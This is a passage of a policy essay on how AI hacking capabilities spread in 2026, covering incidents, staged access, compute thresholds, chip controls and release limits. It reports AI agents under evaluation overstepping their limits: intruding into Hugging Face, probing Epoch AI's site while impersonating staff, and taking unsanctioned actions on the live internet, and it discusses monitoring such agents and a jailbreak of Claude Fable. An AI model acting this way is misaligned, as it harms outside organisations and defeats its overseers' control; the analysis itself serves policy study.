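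Nobody keeps such records for an open-weight model on a private machine. An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that an AI agent running on someone's own computer leaves the same traces as a human user, because both work through the same hardware, browser and internet connection. Investigators would have to look for unusual patterns in network traffic or tool use. The same engineer called models that run on hardware costing less than $5,000 "really not that smart". That is one person's judgement, but the models that worry hacking experts most, such as GLM-5.3, do need much more expensive machines. Renting those machines leaves a payment record, though the rental company may know the customer's name but not what the model is doing.

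### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked or probed the systems of real organisations several times. In at least four of the six cases below, someone was testing the agents at the time. In all six, a developer or professional tester was supposed to have the model under control, so the cases indicate how much central control helps those in charge see what their models are doing.

AISI, one of the testers, recorded 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking tests, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). AISI believes that these actions were unsuccessful and caused no real harm. In three events in October, agents that an outside company was evaluating probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they reached no private data.

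| Case | When it happened | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's case | May | By September | Confirmed in September |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July |
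| AISI's hacking tests | 25–28 July | By 5 August | By 5 August |
| Epoch AI's website | October | By 13 November | 13 November |

The public learned of the Medicare case 84 days after it happened, and of the earliest Anthropic breach after at least three months. Some of that time may have gone into investigation and into warning the victims, which AISI did before it published. But the Medicare case also went undiscovered for at least six weeks. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack much faster, though still a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion.

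The agents had left plenty of evidence. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face case, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR (2026) examined a period that began on 26 June and included activity leading up to the attack. Signs of trouble may therefore have been in OpenAI's records for more than three weeks before it made the connection. A company that runs thousands of agents at once collects far more text than its staff can read, so it has to rely on automatic monitors to find the important parts.

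People can also misunderstand a record they have read. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company invented a name for the target of one test and only recently discovered that a real internet domain had the same name. In a handful of runs, models had tried to get into the real domain. Before the staff knew about the coincidence, they could easily have mistaken such a run for a normal attack on the simulated company.

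However, developers and testers could reconstruct these events because they held logs. OpenAI gave outside investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment for its review but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for it. If someone had carried out the same attack with an open-weight model on private servers, Hugging Face could still have noticed the intrusion, but no developer would have had a transcript to match it with. The investigators might never have learned that an AI system was responsible, or why it acted that way.

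This is a substantial advantage of closed models, but primarily for the developer. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI conducted its investigation. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for bringing in independent researchers early, but other companies might not do the same.

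The table also can't show how much the developers missed, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed. The closest figure to a rate is AISI's 19 instances in 122 attempts, or about 16%, but these come from two tests with the models' safety filters switched off. AISI attributes part of the result to its test design, and says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, but people usually have less reason to check an agent's records step by step outside a test.

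## Whether a lead at the frontier gives defenders enough time

Outsiders can often learn that a dangerous capability exists before it spreads, though they may see little of how people use it afterwards. New capabilities usually appear first in the best-funded laboratories. If such a laboratory warns everyone else and gives defenders access to its model, the defenders may be able to repair the weak points before others can match the model, and the capability would then do much less harm as it spread.

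The argument has five premises:

1. The first developer notices the new ability.
2. It keeps the model from people who would misuse it.
3. The people who have to build the defences get to use the model.
4. They build the defences, and those at risk install them, before others match the model.
5. The defences still work once attackers have many cheap copies.

Hacking in 2026 provides the best test so far, with 143 days between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3.

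### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time available an adaptation buffer. It runs from the date when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability to the date when it becomes widely available:

buffer = t_spread − t_foreseen

The lag in hacking tests begins when the first model has the ability. A good forecast can start the buffer before then, making it longer than the lag. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or by delaying open releases.

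Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that someone would attempt them. She rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore stop such models from spreading indefinitely, because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She therefore supports restricted release to gain time, but not as a permanent solution.

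Much of what she would do with that time needs no AI. Governments could prepare the operators of critical infrastructure for AI-driven attacks, plan for recovery, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, where they define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of AI capabilities.

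Toner admits that the buffer could be too short. Several dangers might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, as Z.ai's post-training did for GLM-5.2's base model. Toner is also less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that try to take power themselves, because nobody has experience with that problem.

### Noticing the ability and holding it back

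Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's hacking ability even though it had not trained the model specifically to hack. The ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). A similar jump in biology, where designs are much harder to check, might go unnoticed for longer.

A developer that notices a jump in its model's hacking ability may not warn the public. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and have barred people from sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. An expert interviewed by SecurityWeek thinks Chinese law sends the country's best security research to state intelligence. If a Chinese developer reached the next level of hacking ability first, its government might learn of the flaws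 the model found well before users elsewhere did.

Withholding a model from customers also doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own use of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of an OpenAI evaluation. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called even more capable. According to a Lawfare analysis, rules focused on release miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models in internal use. The lead at the frontier gave Hugging Face no time to prepare, because the attack came from a leading laboratory rather than from somebody who had caught up with one.

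### Which defenders received the model

Staged access means giving a capable model to selected users before, or instead of, the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. It also gave over 40 other organisations access at launch, and about 150 more joined in June. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

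Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted around 1,500 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview was released. The count does not show how much Glasswing, Daybreak and publicly available models each contributed.

Mosk tried to isolate Glasswing's effect by comparing 13 of its members with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He estimated

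log(1 + N) = company effect + month effect + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws disclosed in a company's products in a month, and access changes from 0 to 1 when the company gets the model. The company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the month effect for changes that affect all of them. Mosk found that β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more flaws per company each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous number. When he ran the same analysis as if the project had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

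Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison, because most are much smaller and they disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large companies from other countries and found a β of 0.339, or about 40% more disclosures, with weaker statistical support. He had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have received the model in June. The shorter period could explain much of the difference between the two estimates, because the increase relative to the Chinese companies was also only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

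Some of the increase came from people who never had the model. Finds by the members' own security teams rose from about 4 per company each month to 32, which explains about a third of the increase. Reports by outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credited finds in 2024. If these newcomers used public AI models, Mythos Preview is responsible for less than the full 120% increase.

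After the launch, more experienced outsiders changed where they looked. Those who had worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than before, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. Part of the fall may be the continuation of an earlier trend, but some of the benefit probably reached companies without access.

Excluding these companies can also put people outside China at risk. Tenda and TOTOLINK, two Chinese router makers, together had 906 disclosed flaws in the year Mosk studied. Attackers use flaws in such routers to build networks of infected devices that can attack targets anywhere. A defender with the best model can therefore still face attacks through equipment whose maker was not allowed to use that model.

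### Repairing software within five months

Finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker has written a patch and they have installed it. By convention, finders publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If a company took 90 days to write a patch and its users took another 45 to install it, a flaw found on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have been fixed eight days before GLM-5.3 came out. A flaw found two weeks later would have been fixed six days after that release.

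Some companies are much faster. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing members took longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But his data cover only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

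The volunteers who maintain much open-source software are much further behind. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

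The real number of repairs is probably higher, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Some findings are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. But more than two months after GLM-5.3 came out, even ten times as many fixes would cover less than 6% of the list.

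Mosk could not observe when users installed patches, and many users are slow to install them. A patch also shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH in November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now offers some customers AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. This saves time, but a faulty patch could break something. SonicWall has told owners of some older firewalls to stop relying on them, so those owners have to buy new devices.

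Even a company with the best model may not find a flaw first. Broadcom, which owns VMware, was one of Glasswing's first members. By early September, a suspected Chinese espionage group was exploiting an unknown flaw in a VMware product, and Broadcom released a fix more than two months later.

Mosk also checked whether these disclosures led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws disclosed in members' products within a month. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. But the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to the other large companies, so the share fell mainly because members disclosed many flaws that nobody was attacking. If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall, but Mosk thinks it is too early to see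 this.

His result is also weak evidence about what happens after the buffer ends. The comparison with the other large companies covers flaws disclosed up to the end of May and attacks in the following three months, so it ends in late August, just as GLM-5.3 became available.

### Fixed thresholds and contests with an opponent

Whether defences hold up against cheap copies depends partly on what an attacker needs the model to do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare frontier models with what they call meek models, whose developers spend a constant amount on training compute while the leaders spend exponentially more. Both groups benefit from better chips and methods. If these improvements multiply the meek developers' effective compute by a each year, and the leaders' grows by a larger factor b, the gap in performance after t years is

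P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

C₀ is the compute both started with, and P converts compute into performance. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure of performance meek if this gap eventually shrinks to zero, and mighty if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both groups end up close to the limit. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

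The same two models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose that an attack consists of independent steps, and that the attacker fails if any step goes wrong. Early on, the leading model gets 1% of steps wrong and its follower 2%. Some years later, both have improved, but the leader more so:

| | Leader, early | Follower, early | Leader, later | Follower, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
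| Errors per step | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Success at a 32-step attack | 72.5% | 52.4% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Longest attack that succeeds half the time | 69 steps | 34 steps | 6,931 steps | 693 steps |

For someone defending a network that takes 32 steps to break into, the leader's advantage has almost disappeared, even though it has grown from twofold to tenfold when measured by the length of attack the leader can complete.

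Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms depend mainly on whether a model reaches a fixed threshold of capability, such as being able to reproduce a software flaw or guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Others depend on abilities that have no obvious limit or that matter relative to an opponent's, such as attacking more targets, attacking faster and adapting to active defenders. Against this second kind of harm, a bank whose security team uses a better model than its attackers may keep its advantage for as long as its model remains better.

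These results concern the long run. Even on a measure where the gap eventually shrinks, it can grow first, and leaders can slow their followers by keeping new methods secret. The results also do not show whether diffusion favours attackers or defenders, since one model may be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them.

Attackers with cheap copies can also keep searching for whatever flaws remain. Suppose that defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws in a system and that an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one still works is

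1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Defenders do better if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws first, and there is some sign that the models do. Hackaday reports that OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. When finds overlap, each repair is more likely to stop a real attack, but a flaw waiting for a patch is also less likely to stay secret.

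### Open weights as a defensive tool

Staged access leaves most defenders out, and in July Hugging Face found that it could not rely on ordinary paid access to investigate an attack. After its monitoring detected the intrusion, its staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran another model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the later analysis.

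Other defenders have had similar trouble. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer Claude models increasingly refuse to analyse exploit code, and that this was a reason to keep using the older Opus 4.6 for security work.

Open weights have other advantages for defenders. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen credentials in its logs never left the company, and nobody could cut off its access to the model halfway through. Users of closed models have no such assurance, since the American government temporarily restricted access to Mythos and Fable in 2026. Companies in countries that Anthropic does not serve cannot use its models at all. Open weights also help researchers, as Black, Hanke and colleagues could test how well the filtering in Evo 2 resisted further training only because its developers had published the weights.

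This is a good argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing models that write exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs, and GLM-5.2 did this well despite being much worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. A developer could try to publish only models that read logs well but can't write exploits, although GLM-5.3 shows how quickly further training can add that skill.

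Developers of closed models could also meet more of the need by approving defenders before an emergency. In May, Anthropic described a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals. Such a programme could help a company like Hugging Face, but not one in a country that Anthropic excludes. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

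### When no defence is ready

More time helps only if there is a defence to build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a case he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with simple materials, for example by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In any large population, a few people would want to destroy a city, and no defence would protect it from the blast. A warning five months or even five years earlier might let some people leave the cities, but it would not make the weapon harder to build. Bostrom thinks preventing such destruction would take extremely effective policing, with surveillance close enough to stop people before they acted.

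Easy nukes are hypothetical weapons that could be made from common materials with little skill. One successful use would do enormous harm, and there would be no adequate defence. Real nuclear weapons require scarce materials and considerable skill. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, non-proliferation has been very costly, but the need for enriched uranium has made it at least somewhat enforceable.

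Software exploits are now cheap and increasingly easy to make, but most do limited damage, and a patch can protect everyone who installs it. Attacks on power grids and other essential services come closer to Bostrom's case, because many people depend on vulnerable equipment that operators may need years to replace. But operators can still disconnect systems or prepare manual backups, and there are no equivalent defences against a nuclear blast.

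AI systems that act against human interests could resemble easy nukes in another way, since a single frontier-level system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Fogelson and colleagues point out that safety would then depend on the worst such system that anyone runs. More developers at that level would mean more chances of disaster. But if well-behaved systems can jointly contain a bad one, safety depends on how most systems behave, and diffusion might even help. Nobody has tested either possibility at the scale that matters.

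An engineered pandemic is the closest match among the misuse risks. One release could spread around the world, and defences take a long time to prepare. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public almost a year after scientists published the virus's genome, so a lag of four or five months would be far too short to prepare a vaccine. Making such a weapon still isn't easy, because it takes materials and laboratory skill. Governments can also start on some of Toner's measures, such as protective equipment and disease monitoring, before a model can design a pathogen, because they don't need to know which one to expect.

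## Rules built on compute thresholds, chip controls and limits on release

Governments have started to write the four assumptions into law. Some rules impose duties on anyone who trains a model with enough computing power, and some depend on how much a developer earns. The United States also restricts chip exports and, for 18 days in 2026, restricted access to two models.

| Instrument | What brings a case under it | What has to be true for it to work | How true that was in late 2026 |
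|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Dangerous models take large training runs | True of most frontier models, doubtful for GLM-5.3 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for high-revenue developers | Dangerous models come from large runs by rich companies | True at the frontier, increasingly false for a fixed level of capability |
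| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests as California | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's revenue | Developers of dangerous models earn a lot | Largely true at the frontier, irrelevant to people who modify published models |
| US chip export controls | A chip's performance and the buyer's home country | Few companies make the chips, and sellers know who uses them | First part true, second part often false |
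| Limits on releasing a model | A judgement about that model | Users cannot get the same capability elsewhere | True of hacking for about five months after Mythos Preview |

### What the thresholds cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

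All these thresholds rely on developers to report their own compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent technical way to check the figures. The UK has no threshold and tests models by agreement with their developers.

GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to rival Mythos Preview at writing exploits, may fall below every compute threshold in the table. By the rough estimate given earlier, training its base model took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If post-training added a fifth, the total was 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold and about a thirteenth of the Californian one. Z.ai may have used more, but the total would reach 10²⁵ only if post-training took over half as much compute as the base model.

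The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but its staff have to notice the model first. People who modify someone else's model are even less likely to come under the rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally count as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and Z.ai's post-training may have used less than that.

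### How a fixed threshold ages

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need a tenth as many after

t = ln 10 / ln a

years. At three of the rates that researchers have estimated, the wait is:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until the capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP | Until it needs 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
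| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A model as capable as one that California's threshold covers today could therefore fall below the stricter European threshold in seven months to about two years.

Meanwhile, the leading developers' training runs keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that now uses 10²⁶ operations would use 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching what that developer has today would by then take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A single threshold therefore can't both cover only the frontier, which would require raising it 16-fold, and keep covering today's capability, which would require lowering it ninefold.

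So far, the pressure has been to raise the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to move it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Act allows the Commission to change the number but gives no formula for doing so. A higher threshold would spare the developers of many harmless models the paperwork, but it would also leave models like GLM-5.3 even further below the threshold.

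American export rules for computers followed the same pattern in the 1990s. Exporters needed a licence for machines above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so the government raised the limit to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, about 27 times the 1996 figure. Officials could revise the threshold, but each increase gave up control of the machines between the old limit and the new one. In December 2000 Congress's auditors called the system ineffective, largely because a buyer could link many weaker machines together.

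### The case for a threshold as a first filter

Epoch AI accepts that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability but still finds it useful. Developers allocate compute before a training run starts, auditors can examine it afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most. A threshold could therefore identify the models whose capabilities should be tested more closely.

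Regulators could correct for more efficient pretraining by updating the compute threshold, but changes in how developers train models are harder to correct for. When European officials drafted their rule, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, so counting pretraining alone captured nearly all of it. A distilled model now gets much of its ability from a teacher model, whose training compute usually counts only towards the teacher's own total. The European rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, which President Biden's order left out. Neither counted the compute for the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

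Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued more broadly in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold set in advance is likely to miss the models that matter. One of her examples is Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms BLOOM, a model from two years earlier with 176 billion. She would prefer regulators to adjust thresholds as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk. Cohere makes smaller models than the leading companies do, but later evidence on GLM-5.3 supports her argument.

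Her objection applies more strongly to a threshold used to decide which models are safe than to one used to decide which models to test first. But the second use still fails if nobody tests models below the threshold.

### Controls on chips

The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

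In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its controls on chips below 21,000 TPP that also stay under a limit on memory speed. The Bureau had previously presumed it would refuse a licence for these chips, which include Nvidia's H200, but now decides case by case. Sellers must show, among other things, that the United States has enough supply and that they have checked the customer and guarded against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

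Remote access had been the largest gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company could not freely buy the best chips, but it could rent them in another country. On 16 November the Bureau issued a rule against such rentals, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

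Under the rule described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China, Russia or about 20 other places access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres must check who owns their customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their use.

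Even below this limit, a company with 750 H100s could repeat the reported training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. A data centre could also mistake a front company for an ordinary customer. But someone trying to train a model using 10²⁶ operations would need many such arrangements at once, and each would increase the risk of discovery.

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so controls on China's chips are also an indirect control on how soon a dangerous capability becomes free to download. Their effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without them. After four years of controls, Chinese open-weight models trailed the American frontier by about four months on hacking. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims and have serious side effects.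 Critics writing in Lawfare call it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying AI to its rivals. Neither argument shows that the controls fail at the more modest aim of slowing the spread of AI capabilities.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Officials can also try to control a finished model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced that exporters would need a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. The government never enforced the requirement, and the rule of November 2026 repealed it.

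On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

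The reason was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found what the government called a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable, the public version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier model releases.

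The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first, and OpenAI complied.

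Anthropic had an interest in playing the jailbreak down, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But if Anthropic described the technique correctly, the order removed two models to block something that users could get from a competitor. The government would have had a better case if the jailbreak had unlocked full exploit writing, which no open-weight model could do in June. Even so, GLM-5.3 came out 77 days after the order, with abilities close to those of Mythos Preview.

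The approach then became more general but not much clearer. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June, but by mid-October the administration had not published the framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. In August, the Japanese report *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (クラウド Watch, 2026) said that the review leaves out open-weight models. If so, the government reviews models that a developer can withdraw after release but exempts those that nobody can withdraw. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) opposes a ban on open weights but also opposes this exemption, because ordinary use of either kind of model carries foreseeable risks.

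### Restricting open weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. In response, the American government reportedly considered trade restrictions on Moonshot, financial sanctions and an order making American companies liable if they host Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

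None of these measures would stop a determined person from downloading the file. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Congress has so far restricted only what government bodies use, for example by ordering the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. American courts may also treat weights as a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled and wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections.

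A ban on hosting would mostly affect the many ordinary business users. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a November congressional report that found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests through the service OpenRouter in August. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Cursor's developer had built its own coding model on one of Moonshot's. A hosting ban would hardly affect an attacker with rented servers, though it might affect someone who relied on a convenient hosted version.

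The United States could instead forbid its own developers to publish capable weights. Just Security objects that this would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. How much a ban would reduce danger depends on who publishes the most capable weights. In 2026 Chinese companies do, so an American ban would do little to keep a capability rare. If an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of GLM-5.3, a ban might delay the spread of its abilities by months.

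A Chinese restriction would matter more. Sharma writes that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models. If it adopts them, open-weight models could fall considerably further behind, unless developers elsewhere released comparable ones. GLM-5.3 would stay available in either case.

Short of a ban, a regulator could require tests before publication or a delay to give defenders time to prepare, as Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue against treating release as a simple choice between open and closed.

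### Barnett's warning

All these instruments control AI that people go on developing. Barnett asks whether governments could still stop its development if they decided that the danger was too great. He finds 15 ways they could lose that option and sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Difficult or almost impossible to undo | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Tampering with monitors |
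| Usefulness of thresholds | Distributed training, failed limits on research, better algorithms, new kinds of AI | – |
| Dangerous models | Creating one, releasing one, releasing one that can survive by itself | – |
| Politics | Society's dependence on AI, a less favourable balance of power | Lobbying by companies, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

He regards five of the 15 as almost impossible to undo: better algorithms, new kinds of AI and all three involving dangerous models. Several also make others worse. For example, the more chips governments lose track of, the more somebody can do with distributed training.

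*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that Aaron Scher, Barnett and other colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025, describes the regime Barnett wants to keep possible. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Anyone who owned linked chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to put them in monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier for Huawei's site at Horinger, 16 H100s would need about three years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so hiding a cluster just below the limit would achieve little at first.

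People could keep using existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. This would preserve most of AI's current economic value, but the world would give up whatever larger models might have contributed to medicine or science. Even Open Athena's charitable training run, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal.

Restrictions on research would be harder to accept because the state would supervise what scientists study. If methods improve 16-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today drops below the treaty's limit in under two years. Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict research into better general-purpose AI to delay it by more than a few months. They could regularly interview researchers about their work, which he thinks might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. This approach would fail if AI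 systems learned to do the research themselves.

States would also have to let rivals verify that they had no secret programmes, and to threaten violators credibly. Barnett mentions military force as an extreme case. He cites the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow as evidence that hostile states can accept intrusive inspections, though he doubts that today's leaders would. Missiles are also easier to count than copies of a model. The plan becomes far more expensive once a catastrophically dangerous model exists.

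He does not call for the treaty now. Governments should first do what keeps it possible:

- find out where existing chips are, and require new ones to prove their location in order to work
- restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that few places can produce advanced chips
- pay for research into devices that distinguish training from inference
- require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, possibly with inspectors permanently on site
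- exchange information with rival states about data centres and AI progress.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That uncertainty would support acting early at any date, so governments cannot use it to decide how much to spend. His argument is stronger for cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as incident reports, than for his proposal to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers.

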